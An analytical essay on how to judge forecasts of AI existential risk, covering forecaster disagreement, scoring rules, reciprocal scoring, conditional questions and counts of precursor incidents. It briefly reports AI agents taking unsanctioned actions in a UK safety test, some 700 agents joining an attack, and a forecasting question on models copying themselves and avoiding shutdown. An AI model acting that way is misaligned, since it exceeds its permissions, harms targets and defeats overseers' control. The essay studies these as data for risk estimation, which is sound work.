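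The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reported that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The institute asked both groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

One of the best asked whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger said that the sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. A coherent forecaster's estimate must stay the same on average, so a negative answer should lower it to x, where

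0.01 × 1% + 0.99x = 0.1%, or x = 0.091%.

The sceptics were thus 99 percent confident that their forecasts would end up almost unchanged. Even the best question would have narrowed the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, averaged over the possible answers.

Timing explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in most economically important work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, which included extinction or the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave it 30 percent, so the two groups nearly agreed, though over a period too long for anyone now alive to see the result.

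## Judging AI-risk forecasts that cannot be scored

Governments must decide whether to use the 2022 tournament's long-run forecasts before those forecasts can be scored. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against using them. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity, but they think the numbers are far too unreliable to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly.

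### The case against using the numbers

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. Its estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts as similar, but they are still good enough for selling insurance. Forecasters of extinction from AI have tried much looser comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

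A good theory can make up for a missing record. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these models don't cover loss of control over AI.

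Without a reference class or a theory, a forecaster can only point to her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that we can't tell from track records who exaggerates small risks, even when the past events are similar to the one being forecast.

### Can a record expose exaggerated risks?

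The second claim rests on a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that he says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They call G's kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

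Those figures are so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1 percent, and the luck on all other questions cancels out. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The average difference per question and its variance are then approximately:

| Score | Average difference | Variance | Questions needed |
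|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ε²/4 | ε²/4 | 140,000 |
| Brier | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 | 100,000 |

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent. A test of only such questions would need about 1,400 of them under the logarithmic score and 1,000 under the Brier score. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone forecasts 1 percent for events with a one-in-a-million chance, and none of 300 independent events happens, the results would favour the one-in-a-million forecast by 20 to 1.

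Evaluators can in principle detect exaggeration, but averaging over all kinds of questions will hide it. It is harder to find hundreds of independent questions that call for the same judgement as AI extinction. The lack of a reference class therefore makes it difficult to evaluate forecasters as well as to make forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. They say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score penalizes forecasts more for being too low than for being too high. This is a mistake. She should report the average, as they correctly state in a footnote. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Her best report under any strictly proper rule is the average, 0.37 percent. That is well above her middle value of 0.1 percent, but it is her actual probability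 for the event, so the rule hasn't inflated her estimate.

### Replies from forecasters

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the use of probabilities. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus at the time and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. She also thinks changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

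This is a good example of a forecast responding to news, but it is weak evidence of skill because Hickman chose it knowing that the invasion had happened.

In another of her examples, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both would become more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand after one. The other person gives it an 80 percent chance and would go up to 10.2 percent.

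The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, alone gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate. To be consistent, her estimate after an attack could be at most one in 10,000. The worried person's numbers are consistent if he would lower his estimate to 9.2 percent when no attack occurs. The sceptic's contradiction supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if she had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely". But passing this check shows only that a person's beliefs fit together, and both 0.0001 percent and 10 percent can pass it.

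#### Does precision carry information?

Friedman, Baker and colleagues provide better evidence in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges, like those in one set of guidelines for US intelligence analysts, and rounded each forecast to the middle of its range. If the exact numbers were just noise, rounding shouldn't have made the scores worse.

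The lowest range runs from 0 to 14 percent, so rounding turns every forecast in it into about 7 percent. The table shows how much this worsened scores in that range. Negative numbers mean rounding helped.

| | Brier, average | Brier, median | Logarithmic, average | Logarithmic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 85.8% | 32.2% | 70.4% | 55.0% |
| All forecasters | 3.4% | −0.5% | −1.1% | −7.5% |

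Rounding clearly destroyed information in superforecasters' low probabilities. For forecasters as a whole, the results were mixed, and rounding improved the typical logarithmic score. A US Holocaust Memorial Museum article on the research reports Friedman's comment that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. At low probabilities, the benefit of precision is much clearer for superforecasters than for other forecasters.

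The study shows that the best forecasters' low numbers are better than a flat 7 percent, but it can't show whether anyone can tell 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent. To avoid infinite penalties under the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues replaced forecasts of zero with 1 percent. They also found that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 levels of probability, each about 9 percentage points wide if equally spaced. The forecasts' average horizon was only 76 days.

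*Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events with low base rates over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Whether specialists have an advantage seems to depend on the subject, which casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that, if we trust anyone on AI risk, it should be forecasting experts rather than AI experts.

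#### What survives

The objections about the reference class and the theory still hold against a specific probability of extinction, because none of the replies gives a method that would lead a neutral person to 3 percent instead of 0.38 percent. But being unprecedented doesn't make an event impossible to forecast. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that, on one view, every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and largely agree that unique events can have probabilities.

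Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy also assumes that those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their estimates, while those who oppose restrictions need not. One may accept this as a political principle, but it isn't a finding about forecasts. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is also acting as though the risk were below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a forecast that also lacks a reference class, a theory and a track record.

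### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, is one substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing her answer. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and that this work leads everyone to the same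 answer, the others must do it too if they want to win. This is why Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong records.

They also give a more general model. A forecaster who puts in effort e receives a noisy signal about the true answer θ, and more effort makes it less noisy. She then chooses her forecast f to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of the other forecasts and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The weights α and π measure how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. Her best forecast is

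(α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π).

In the model, everyone's signal is right on average, so a forecaster's best guess about the others matches her best guess about the truth, and she reports it honestly. But if she believes the risk is 1 percent, expects the others to say 4 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will say 3.25 percent.

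#### Errors that both teams share

If all the signals are too high by the same amount, every forecaster reports too high a number and still collects her full prize. More effort removes the random noise but not the shared error. Two teams that both say 3 percent when the truth is 0.03 percent get perfect scores, and anyone who gives the right answer is penalised.

Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a forecaster finds useful information, such as an untranslated article, that the other team may have missed. If each of the 50 people on that team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent, so she should use it. This calculation depends on independence, as the binomial test for loan defaults did. If everyone on the other team reads the same English-language sources, 50 people may be little more likely than one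 to find the article.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, which gives future participants an easy answer to agree on. Forecasts in a later tournament could vary less simply because people started from the published figures.

#### The experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about end-of-month outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table shows errors relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

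| Incentive | Median error, central forecast | Average error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The accuracy and matching groups did about equally well on the main measure, which used people's central forecasts (p = 0.40). The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group when the researchers scored the full range of values people thought possible (p = 0.03).

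The first result doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. The average errors on the central forecasts differ by 0.06, with a 95 percent margin of about 0.13 either way, so matching could be worse by as much as 0.19. A difference that large would cancel the whole benefit of paying for accuracy.

Participants in the experiment in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) had to predict the answers of a group more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than predicting their equals would have. That incentive is weaker in a real tournament, where superforecasters predict other superforecasters. The questions were about ordinary quantities less than a month ahead, so the experiment didn't test small probabilities or shared errors about the distant future.

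In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. They converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence that the recommendations were right, because the method rewards agreement.

A later proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), rightly treats scores of this kind as imperfect proxies, to be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias or help predict objective outcomes. Reciprocal scoring seems useful for getting people to work hard on questions that nobody can resolve. But it doesn't help choose between two groups that disagree, because each could predict its own members' forecasts well.

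### Questions that would change people's minds

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change the long-run estimate. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about what would make them more or less worried about extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how their forecast of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen.

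A question is informative if the forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate substantially. A question about an event that would alarm her is not very informative if she thinks the event almost impossible. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

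The ninefold gain starts from a very low base. Answering the most informative popular question was worth 0.28 percent as much as learning whether AI would cause extinction. The best new question resolving by 2030 was worth 3.55 percent. It asked whether AI systems would, for example, freeze assets or restrict movement for a substantial part of a country's population. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050, was worth 6.34 percent.

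These are averages over very few people. If seven of the eight had rated the best question at 1.5 percent and the eighth had rated it at 40 percent, the average would be almost the same. The forecasters also predicted how they would change their minds, and nobody will know whether they would react that way until the events occur. Even if they do, a question that changes people's minds doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the truth.

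#### The two groups at 20 and 0.12 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute used similar questions in its follow-up to the tournament. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk, so the arguments made during the project probably explain only part of the small change.

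Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement either. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the concerned group mostly asked about progress in making AI follow human intentions, while the sceptics asked about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Settling one group's most important question might therefore not change the other group's views. One of the best questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that errors could spread within a group.

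The institute reports that at least half of each group had a question whose answer would be worth at least 5 to 10 percent as much as learning whether AI causes a catastrophe. It illustrates this with two imaginary participants, who each give their question a 20 percent chance of resolving as yes. The last two rows of the table show how much the answer would reduce each participant's expected penalty, as a share of the reduction from learning the final outcome.

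| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Informativeness, logarithmic score | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Informativeness, Brier score | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The logarithmic figures match the institute's range. The sceptic's question is more informative under the logarithmic score, but the concerned participant's is more informative under the Brier score. The scoring rule therefore affects which questions look worth asking, even though nobody is scoring the long-run forecasts.

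### Counting lesser incidents

A third substitute is to count precursors, less serious events that could be early signs of a catastrophe. They happen more often, so we can measure their rate. The incidents of 2026 show how difficult this is in practice.

The total number of AI incidents depends on what counts as one event. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that a test by the UK AI Security Institute had produced 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AFP reported the same month that about 700 AI agents had joined a single attack. According to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026), incidents at Meta and Google arose in tests run by the same contractor.

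| Unit counted | UK test | Attack | Meta and Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, agents and companies | 19 | 700 | 2 | 721 |
| Runs, attacks and companies | 10 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Tests, attacks and contractors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the UK test, 122 runs produced 19 unsanctioned actions, or 16 per 100 runs, but only 10 runs (8 percent) had any. If the actions had been scattered at random, about 18 runs would have had at least one, so the actions were clustered. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95 percent range of about 4 to 15 percent for the share of runs with an unsanctioned action. The true uncertainty is larger if the runs used the same AI systems or similar tasks.

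Whether we count agents or attacks matters most for the attack. If the 700 agents had acted independently, we could estimate how often agents do this to within about 8 percent. But they all joined the same attack, and a single attack is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 attacks over a period of the same length. The next attack could also involve far fewer or far more agents.

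The incidents at Meta and Google count as two if the companies' AI systems caused them, but as one if the cause was how the contractor ran its tests. In that case, they may be better evidence about the contractor than about AI.

A rate also needs a denominator. The UK figures include the runs in which nothing happened, but there is no public count of all the tests that companies ran in 2026. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, or that companies are running more tests, noticing more incidents or disclosing more of them.

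#### From precursors to catastrophes

Even a perfectly measured precursor rate doesn't give the rate of catastrophes. We also need the chance q that a precursor turns into a catastrophe:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × q.

With three precursors a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance (q) that each leads to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.003 a year. If we count 721 precursors a year and keep the same q, it rises to 0.72. Each way of counting precursors therefore needs its own q, and no one has the data to estimate any of them.

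Counting smaller events more carefully does not tighten the bound on the expected number of catastrophes unless other knowledge links the two. As with a loan portfolio without defaults, n independent precursors that pass without a catastrophe give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on q, the chance that a precursor leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying this by the n precursors gives a bound of about three expected catastrophes in the period, whatever n is. We would get the same bound just from observing that no catastrophe happened.

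For asteroids, physics and thousands of observed impacts show how much rarer large impacts are than small ones. Suppose AI incidents followed a similar pattern, in which events S times as large are S^α times as rare. An event a million times as large as a typical incident would then be a million times as rare if α is 1, but only a thousand times as rare if α is 0.5. We can't determine from a handful of incidents which value is right, or whether a catastrophe would be a larger version of the same thing at all. Companies may also tighten their controls after each incident, so an incident could make a catastrophe less likely.

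Counts of precursor incidents can still help compare forecasters, provided they predicted the counts beforehand. If an incident happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance did better than one who gave it 1 percent. But this compares their forecasts of incidents, and it bears on their forecasts of catastrophe only to the extent that both agreed in advance that it would.

### Deciding without a ranking

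A user needs to know which forecaster is better only if their probabilities fall on different sides of her action threshold. The threshold is higher for a precaution that removes only part of the risk. One that removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking only if the probability is ten times as high as it would need to be for one that removes all of it. The table applies this to the two groups in the institute's follow-up.

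| Cost as a share of the loss | Removes all the risk | Removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Both groups act | Both groups act |
| 0.05% | Both groups act | Only the concerned group acts |
| 1% | Only the concerned group acts | Only the concerned group acts |
| 5% | Only the concerned group acts | Neither group acts |

The dispute over whether the risk is 0.12 or 20 percent doesn't change whether to take a cheap precaution that works or an expensive one that hardly does. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project similarly wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

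Applying this test requires an estimate of how much a precaution would reduce the risk, and a forecast of extinction doesn't provide one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make this criticism of forecasts in general. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, by its own account, and human researchers checked and revised it.)

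The test also requires a finite loss. Some people value extinction at minus infinity because it would prevent all future lives. The threshold is then zero, so every precaution with any chance of helping is worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

When the groups do fall on different sides of the threshold, the user can ask how much trust in the higher estimate would be enough to justify acting. If she gives the concerned group a probability w of having the right number and the sceptics the rest, her own probability is

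w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%.

For a threshold of 1 percent, she should act if w is above 4.4 percent. For a threshold of 5 percent, w must be above about 25 percent. Whether w is above such a cutoff is often easier to judge than which group is better. But this method gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number. If the concerned group had said 100 percent, a w of 0.9 percent would be enough to pass the 1 percent threshold. She therefore needs some reason to think the high estimate is serious.

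She can also prepare a precaution now and decide later whether to use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios and deciding in advance which observable events would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without human help. Incident counts could also prompt a reassessment if officials decide beforehand what counts as one incident. With a threshold of ten incidents, the reports from 2026 would trigger a review if officials counted runs or agents, but not if they counted tests, attacks and contractors.
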